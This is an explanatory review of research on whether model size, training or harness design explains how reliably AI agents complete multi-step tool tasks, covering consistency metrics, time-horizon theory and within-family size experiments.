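# Does model size explain how reliable AI agents are, and when do targeted fixes help?

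## Agents, model size, reliability and interventions: the terms and the claims in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The model itself produces only text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query, a file edit or a refund, and feeds the results back so the model can produce the next step. Companies now sell agents for writing code, answering customers and running errands, and these agents differ widely in how often they fail and in what ways.

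One explanation for unreliable agents is that their models are too small, and that bigger ones will mostly stop failing. Another is that much of the difference in reliability comes from how developers trained the model and the software they built around it, so a targeted fix might help where extra size would not. Judging between these explanations requires keeping "size", "capability" and "reliability" distinct, because writers on the subject often use them interchangeably.

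### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents. In one task, a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent has a written shop policy and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the shop's records. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both.

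In a correct run, the agent looks up the order, works out the two savings (54.04 and 41.64), tells the customer both amounts, gets her agreement and calls the return tool with the right order number, item number and payment method. After the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and checks that both amounts appeared in the agent's messages.

An agent can fail at almost every step. It may call a tool that does not exist, or call a real one with a malformed argument. If it uses a payment ID that is not in the customer's profile, it gets an error message and has to recover. It may exchange the furniture when it should return the bottle, quote one sum and leave out the other, use up its permitted steps on lookups, or stop early. In one awkward kind of failure, the agent ends with a polite closing message but has not changed the database. Anthropic's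 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists. Categories like these are called failure types, and a model's failure profile is the share of its runs that end in each type.

Benchmark grades can be misleading. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) set agents 100 everyday tasks, one of which was to choose a restaurant from conflicting records. Agents picked the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts at this task, but only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed only because the answer did not name all the files behind it. τ-bench can err in the other direction. An agent that returns the bottle before the customer confirms breaks the shop's policy but can still pass.

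The harness is everything around the model in such a run: the system prompt (the standing instructions), tool definitions, step limit, memory handling and error messages. Anthropic points out that an evaluation of an agent tests the harness and model together. A failure rate therefore describes the combination, even when the headline names only the model.

### Size and its stand-ins

Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of these weights to produce each word fragment, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, as its name indicates. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion, all of them active, so it is the smaller model by total parameters but nine times as large by active ones.

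Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran both models on 445 software-repair tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B did better in all three harnesses tested (78.2% against 69.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness). The difference in active parameters could explain this result, but the two models also come from different releases, and the training may well have changed between them.

Model size is easy to confuse with training computation and capability. Training computation grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a small model trained on a lot of data can use more computation than a large model trained on little. Capability is how well a model performs on average or at its best. It depends on size, training data, training method and computation at run time, such as whether the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts.

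A model's price and product tier track its capability only loosely. In tests by Koc and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5%, though Sol's estimated token cost was about a sixth of Astra's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 21.1%, although "Pro" ordinarily marks the higher tier.

Developers of closed frontier models, the most capable commercial systems of their day, seldom publish parameter counts. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) lists sizes for sixteen open models but not for GPT-5. Researchers who want to include closed models in a comparison use price, tier, release date or a general benchmark score in place of size. However, a trend across release dates reflects everything that developers changed between releases, and size may be a small part of that or no part at all.

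### Average success and reliability

Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into these four parts in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A robust agent keeps working when a user rephrases the request or a tool times out. A predictable agent reports high confidence when it is likely to be right and low confidence when it is not. A safe agent, in their narrow sense, stays within its constraints and does little damage when it fails.

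Two agents can both average 60% on a test but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task 60% of the time.

Three measures distinguish them. One is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A score of 1 means that repeated runs of a task always have the same outcome, and 0 means that they succeed half the time.

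The other two measures, pass^k and pass@k, apply to k runs of the same task. The first is the probability that all k runs succeed, and the second is the probability that at least one does. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where one success in five attempts is of little use. If c of n recorded trials of a task succeeded, they estimate pass^k as the share of all possible k-trial samples that contain only successes, then average over tasks.

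| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| B: solves every task 60% of the time | 60% | 0.04 | 8% | 99% |
| C: always fails | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

An operator who learns which tasks A can do may hand those over and keep the rest. B cannot do any task unattended, but it would be excellent wherever an easy check can pick the good attempt out of five. Agent C scores a perfect 1 for consistency, which is why a consistency score means little unless the average is reported with it.

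Real agents fall between A and B. In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had resembled A, and about 2% if it had resembled B, with the same 61% chance on every task. So some of its failures were on tasks it consistently failed, and many others were due to chance.

The consistency score also tends to be too high for an inconsistent agent when each task is run only a few times, because its successes and failures, like a short series of coin tosses, rarely split evenly. With five runs per task, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, agent B would score about 0.23 on average, although its true value is 0.04.

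### Instructions, tools and training

An intervention is a deliberate change meant to reduce a failure type, and it can act in three places.

The easiest intervention is to change the agent's instructions. Some agents work out the right answer but write it as ordinary text instead of submitting it through the tool that records it. To address this, Karmakar and Chatterjee tried adding "you MUST call submit_decision" to the system prompt.

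Changes to tools and harness alter what surrounds the model but not the model itself. For example, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the developers let it filter the output of its tools before reading it.

Training changes the model's parameters. *CAST* (2026), for example, uses "critique-aware supervision" to train agents that make long chains of tool calls, and measures their success on τ-bench with pass^k. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 percentage points when the researchers moved them to another.

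### The claims in dispute

One view holds that larger or more capable models will remove most failures, so fixes are stopgaps. There is decent evidence for part of this view. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The engineer's harness therefore cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not stop early in this way, so the engineer dropped the resets. *Beyond the Model* (2026) similarly found that for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the advantage of elaborate harnesses over a minimal one generally shrank as models became more capable.

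Another argument is that enough capability must bring reliability, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are nowhere near always succeeding. Until they are, agents like A and B can have the same average success rate and still differ in other ways that matter to an operator.

The phrase "larger or more capable" combines two claims. If better training removes a model's failures without changing its size, that supports the claim about capability and weakens the claim about size. Even the claim about capability may depend on how strictly success is defined. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports results for ten models in seven harnesses. With a score threshold of 0.8, stronger models varied less across harnesses (the rank correlation between a model's mean score and its spread was −0.73). With a threshold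 of 1, the correlation was +0.16, which is negligible for ten models.

The second view is that training and harness matter as much as size. The claim about harnesses looks weak at first sight. Across the twelve models and five harnesses that Koc and colleagues tested, model averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, and harness averages only from 42.9% to 45.2%. Several of the team maintain OpenClaw, the harness that ranked first by a hundredth of a point. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the range of model effects across many benchmarks was 5.2 times that of harness effects. *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 58% of the variation in 8,025 runs on medical tasks to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to the interaction of the two and 18% to chance differences between runs.

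These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because "the model" in each of them combines parameter count, data and training method. A large share for the model is just as compatible with training mattering more than size. The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose to compare. Five polished harnesses will differ little, which lowers the harness's share, while including one very weak model raises the model's share. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness mattered more than the model on memory tasks when only the three main models were compared.

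The third view is that a fix works only when it addresses a failure that the given model actually has. For example, Liu and Han found that with Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two others. This gap coincided with responses being cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a harder set of 45 tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the same two harnesses. Karmakar and Chatterjee reach a similar conclusion about fixes in general. If they are right, averaging over models will hide most of a fix's effect. In Koc and colleagues' results, the harness averages span barely two points, but one model scored about nine points below its own mean with one harness. The opposing view is that some changes help nearly every model, and nothing so far rules that out.

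### What a comparison can isolate

A theoretical argument isolates the effect of size by assumption, so it is only as sound as that assumption. Experiments come closest to isolating it when they run several sizes from one model family in the same harness, because the models then share a developer, a period and much of their training. But developers may train models in the same family on different amounts of data, or train a small model on the output of a large one. Comparisons across developers include the strongest systems, which matters a great deal to anyone deploying them, but size, data, method and date all vary at once, and statistics cannot fully separate their effects.

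Reading through a failed run shows where it went wrong and suggests a cause, but doesn't establish it. An agent that stopped early may have been unable to continue, or may have treated a written answer as enough. Testing a fix can distinguish between these causes because only one thing changes while the model stays the same.

Such a trial needs a control that researchers often leave out: a rerun with nothing changed. On their 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of about 12 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A null effect, meaning a measured change that researchers cannot distinguish from zero, is therefore weak evidence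 when it comes from a few dozen runs. The fix may do nothing for that model, or it may have a useful effect that the test was too small to detect.

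## What theory predicts about size, errors and task length

The theoretical case for expecting better models to be far more reliable is that small errors build up over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this from a deliberately simple model. In this model, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step fails the task.

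Under those assumptions, the agent's chance of getting through t steps is p^t. Setting p^t = s and solving for t gives the agent's horizon at success rate s, which is the task length at which it succeeds at that rate: t = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 61% |
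| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% increases success on a 100-step task by 24 points, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a point, which could look as if progress were slowing. Consistency improves even faster, because succeeding in all eight runs of a 100-step task means completing 800 steps without a failure. An agent with 99% step accuracy would succeed in all eight runs 0.03% of the time, and one with 99.9% would do so 45% of the time. This is the strongest argument that modest gains in capability bring large gains in reliability.

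The formula has no term for model size. A larger model may have a higher p, but better training or a better harness can raise p too. The formula also predicts only small gains in task length for weak models. Raising step accuracy from 60% to 80% extends the 50% horizon from 1.4 steps to 3.1.

### Half-lives and measured horizons

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. His data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long skilled people need for each. For every model, METR fits a curve of success rate against human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the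 tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a task would take a human. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time to failure, this chance is the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

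The model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The table compares the first prediction with Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later figures from METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The ratios were calculated from the published horizons.

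| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (predicted: 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (revised suite) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

All three ratios are lower than predicted. This is consistent with METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An operator who needs an 80% success rate would be too optimistic if they relied on the half-life model.

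The individual figures are rough, though. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models like Opus 4.5. METR also warned that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so the ratio for Mythos Preview is only an upper limit. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

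The 80% horizon is also a less direct measurement than it sounds. METR calculates it from the same fitted curve, by multiplying the 50% horizon by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the curve's steepness. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore depends only on β, and anything that flattens the curve lowers that ratio. A few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the curve. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The ratio rose from roughly a tenth to more than a fifth.

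### Where the assumptions break

Tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for an agent, and this alone can produce a low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's half-life is one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its hazard is constant on every task, but over the whole set its 50% horizon is 2 hours 36 minutes and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. As tasks get longer, success soon falls below 80% because the agent fails many of the hard ones, then falls more slowly because it still completes most of the easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote.

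There is good evidence that difficulty is this uneven. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is also an inconsistent measure of the number of hurdles in a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily.

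Researchers disagree about how to allow for such variation, and the choice greatly affects the 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) models the variation explicitly. For a model that a METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, it estimates an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, and about 5 minutes on tasks drawn at random. METR's figure at the time was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the random-draw definition, and a statistician who works with METR said that his own model gave about double METR's figures. Because these estimates differ so much, we can conclude from a ratio of 0.09 that the simple model fails for Opus 4.5, but we can conclude little about why.

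A second possibility is that the error rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls over time. The hazard fell for every model, so an agent that had survived the early part of a task seemed less likely to fail later. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but the rate at which it fell seemed unrelated to what Hamilton calls model size. He plots that rate against accuracy, so the finding is about capability rather than size, and he warns against making much of it because the data are thin. Ord found the analysis convincing, and in February 2026 he dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

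Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve. When Zhao simulated such a mixture, a Weibull fit wrongly indicated a steeply falling hazard.

Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard changes during a task. If each task has its own constant hazard and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. With a falling hazard, the tasks with the matching single-run success rate would be more than twice as long, and with a rising hazard, less than twice as long. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, but did find evidence of a rising one for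 the five strongest models in the original release. On the revised suite, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

Zhao acknowledges that even a clear result could have two explanations. Earlier errors may make later ones more likely, or long tasks may be harder for agents than their length in human time suggests. METR's data can't separate these explanations because they don't include any task at two lengths. Sinha and colleagues did vary the length of one simple task, and step accuracy fell as the run went on.

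The assumption that agents never recover from errors is also wrong, and it makes the simple model too pessimistic. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs four out of five errors in time, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 346 with no change in step accuracy. Ord originally took the good fit of his model as a hint that agents recover poorly. People's success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, which might mean that they recover better, or only that METR pooled people of differing ability. Recovery at a steady rate would lengthen every horizon by the same factor, so it cannot by itself explain why the ratios fall below 0.32.

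The broader claim that horizons at different success rates grow together has held up better than the predicted ratio. In METR's original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These trends are across release dates, so they do not isolate the effect of model size.

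Theory is little help in predicting how long a task agents can complete at the success rates much paid work requires. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the existing data about equally well, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. Measuring that horizon directly would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Why a fix can help one model and not another

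The compounding formula treats all steps alike, but a targeted fix often acts on only one. Suppose an agent must find the right record, make the right decision and enter that decision with a tool. A run succeeds only if it passes all three stages, so the success rate is the product of the three pass rates, each measured only on runs that reached that stage. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a fix makes the last stage work every time.

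| Agent | Finds record | Decides correctly | Enters decision | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 50% | 40.5% | 81% | 40.5 points |
| Y | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Z | 90% | 90% | 100% | 81% | 81% | 0 |

X and Y make errors equally often when entering decisions, and the fix eliminates these errors in both. X improves greatly overall, but Y barely improves because only 6% of its runs reach the last stage with a correct decision. Z never had the problem. The average gain of 14.5 points is therefore not representative of any of the three.

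A trial on Y would probably show no effect, since even Liu and Han's 445-task test is likely to miss a 3-point difference. But if better training raised each of Y's first two stages to 90%, the same fix would add 40.5 points. The instruction to call submit_decision, which Karmakar and Chatterjee tried, is this kind of last-stage fix.

An agent's failure profile limits how much fixing one type of failure can raise its success rate. If each failed run is labeled by the first stage it failed, the success rate and the shares of all the failure types add up to 100%. Eliminating one type can at best turn every run with that label into a success, so the success rate can rise by no more than that type's share of all runs. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, eliminating a type that accounts for half of the failures can add at most 5 percentage points. If a trial finds a larger gain, the fix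 also changed something else, the labels were wrong, or the result was partly due to chance.

The actual gain is often far below the ceiling, because runs that get past the fixed stage can still fail at later ones. Y fails at the first stage in 80% of its runs. Fixing that stage would raise its success rate from 3% to 15%, a gain of only 12 points. The most common failure type is still the best one for Y to fix first, but the benefit is much smaller than the share of runs that fail that way.

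Whether a targeted fix can help as much as a generally better model depends on how many steps the failure can affect. An agent that is 99% accurate on each of 69 steps completes the whole task half the time. Making one of those steps perfect raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.5%. But if half of its errors are malformed tool calls, which can occur at any step, a harness that prevents them raises step accuracy to 99.5% and the success rate to 71%. A better model that made half as many errors would produce the same gain.

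## Experiments that vary size within one model family

Comparisons within one model family come closest to isolating the effect of size, but differences in how the models were trained can bias the results in either direction. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one in the family (distillation), the small model may do better than its size would suggest, and the comparison will understate the effect of size. If the developer gives the largest model the most careful final tuning, the comparison will overstate the effect. Tuning can make a large difference. On the same tool-use test in *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 scored 42.3% and Llama 3.3 scored 64.0%, though both have 70 billion parameters. A gap between two models is therefore weak evidence of a size effect on its own, and a steady trend over three or four sizes is stronger evidence.

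### Carrying out a given plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model first receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each later message names one word, and the model must reply with the running total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and 57. Since the prompt supplies both the facts and the plan, larger models can only do better by carrying out the steps more accurately.

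The team ran Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion, 100 times each, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. All except the two 4B models got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the compounding formula, a 50% horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

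Horizons grew with size in both families and showed no sign of leveling off, although the team declined to fit a curve to four or fewer sizes. Larger models also lasted longer with reasoning switched on and ten words in each message. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports a similar result for two reasoning models on chains of math problems, where R1-Qwen-32B could reason over longer contexts than R1-Qwen-7B.

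The smaller models could look up a number or add almost perfectly when either was the whole task, but made mistakes when they also had to keep a running total. Taking a majority vote over many answers at each turn helped Gemma3-12B only slightly, and left it less reliable than a larger model answering once, which suggests that the smaller models' mistakes weren't random. Some of the gap between sizes comes from tuning, however. Qwen3-8B often wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the answer belonged, and the team counted these replies as errors.

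A later experiment tests the parts of such a task separately. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 models a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag any code it had already seen. The table covers 20 runs per size. Its middle columns include only runs that had made no mistakes about duplicates by step 173.

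| Model | Runs without a duplicate error by step 173 | Of these, runs with one later | Chance of a first duplicate error per later step | Runs with a counting error at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18 | 1.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17 | 5 | 0.16% | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20 | 2 | 0.05% | 2 of 20 |

Larger models were much better at spotting duplicates, although the difference between 14B and 32B could be due to chance. Counting did not improve in the same way. The 4B model miscounted in 14 runs, but it was a separately tuned variant, so it is a poor comparison. Serval had predicted no counting errors at 32B but found them in two runs. In a separate set of ten runs per size, the median first mistake of any kind came at about step 148 for the 8B model, 173 for the 14B and 101 for the 32B. Ten runs per size is a small sample, but the results are a reason to doubt that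 a larger model in the same family will be better at every part of even a simple job.

### How a model's own mistakes affect it

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by checking whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as runs went on. The growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it could each explain the decline. To separate these explanations, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

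With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but it improved with size. Three models with more than 200 billion total parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including in these three models. The team calls this effect self-conditioning and found that, if anything, it got worse with size. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Larger models do this better, so they may also be more likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers.

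This result is compatible with larger models having longer horizons. A horizon in this experiment ends at the first mistake, and the history contains no errors until then, so self-conditioning cannot shorten it. Self-conditioning does harm only afterward, in tasks where an agent could make a mistake and still finish. Larger models tend to make their first mistake later, but these tests give no reason to expect them to limit the consequences better than smaller ones.

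Reasoning mode did remove the effect. With it on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. This may be because developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct results, which could weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the harness deleted their old reasoning from the conversation. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, which favors the training explanation. But the Gemma3 models' old reasoning stayed in the conversation, so the deletion could still explain the Qwen3 result.

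The team tried two other remedies. Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only if the agent no longer needs anything from the older ones. Telling models to recheck their previous total before each answer helped Gemma3 models at first, but made them run out of context window sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning on gained almost nothing from rechecking, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

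Serval found a similar dependence on history in Qwen3-8B by adding 10 to the model's running count at a single step. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When the harness put the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. Serval ran this test at only one size, and the harness already had the right answer, which a real one often would not have.

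It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a failed action because it fails to generate a better one, and reading the run afterward cannot rule that out.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. The team looked for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, neither Qwen3-32B nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters (about 32 billion of them active), could handle more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, so the whole gain came from training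 and the extra computation spent on reasoning. Among the frontier reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Their developers have not published their sizes, so these results can't be used to measure the effect of size.

### Variation between runs

A larger model could fail less often and still be just as erratic when it does fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

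error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias and no variance, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. The team's main measure is variance as a share of total error.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on, using questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each model answered every question at least 30 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. The researchers then sorted the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models had lower error at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance also made up a smaller share of the remaining error as models grew. On the hardest questions,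 that share stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

Larger models can be more consistent even when variance makes up a larger share of their error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10 (these numbers are invented). The variance halves, but its share of the error rises from 50% to 67%. In the Qwen3 results for the hardest questions, bias also shrank faster than variance as size increased. This is fairly good news for operators, since a rerun may correct an erratic mistake but not a consistent one.

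The length of the work predicted variance better than model size did. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share of variance rose with the length of the reasoning, and it rose almost identically at every Qwen3 size. The same pattern appeared in agents fixing software with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Among runs of the same task, those with more actions than usual had a higher share of variance but about the same average score. So if operators give a better model longer tasks, its failures may not become more predictable. Averaging many answers reduced o4-mini's variance in proportion to the number of answers, but that is rarely an option for an agent whose actions take effect at once, such as issuing a refund.

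Serval's ledger runs weakly suggest that larger models may also fail at less regular times. At 32B, 11 of 20 runs either made a mistake within 25 steps or completed all 400 without one, compared with 2 of 20 at 8B. This difference was not statistically significant under the stricter of Serval's two corrections for running many tests, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

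### Broken tools and backup plans

The errors discussed so far were made by the models themselves or copied from errors they had made. Wang and colleagues studied what agents do when a tool stops working. They built 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. The functions had uninformative names, such as "function_987", so an agent had to search for them and read their documentation. When an agent called the first function that could have led to an answer, the harness disabled that function and returned a message telling the agent to try a different one. Every question had at least two separate solutions, so an alternative was always available.

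| Model | Accuracy, tools working | Accuracy, first tool disabled | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 30.3 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 22.1 | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 25.1 | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 28.8 | 44.9% |

To isolate size, the team ran the same test on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5. Accuracy generally rose with size. The one exception was a Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters, which did worse than a smaller Qwen model because it tended to ignore formatting instructions for its replies. The loss in accuracy from disabling a tool did not shrink as models got larger.

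The larger model is still the better choice here, because it usually scored higher with the tool disabled as well. Measuring the loss in points also makes weak models look more robust than they are, since a model that starts at 10% can't lose more than 10 points. Some loss is to be expected at any size, because an agent whose first route fails may not find another.

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding another route after a function fails, rather than in a general inability to change plans. When the team gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to each question, so that it didn't have to search, disabling one of them reduced its accuracy only slightly. When the team added 78 irrelevant functions, its accuracy after a failure dropped below 40%. The team did not test reasoning models in detail, so the result may not extend to current agents.

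### Does recovery improve with size?

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that model size affects reliability. It measured how often agents eventually succeeded after at least one failed tool call on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling. Smaller models did markedly worse. This may not conflict with the results for disabled tools, because a failed call often produces an error message that points to the faulty argument, whereas an agent with a disabled tool has to look for a replacement.

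However, eventual success is an imperfect measure of recovery, because a larger model is more likely to complete the rest of a task whether or not it deals with the error. *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents from 129 points where an error has already occurred, and scores whether they correct it separately from whether they pass the task. In the AppWorld test environment, agents left the original error in place in 40 of 84 successful runs. In another environment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed between 14 and 18 of 38 tasks and corrected no errors unless it received a repair plan.

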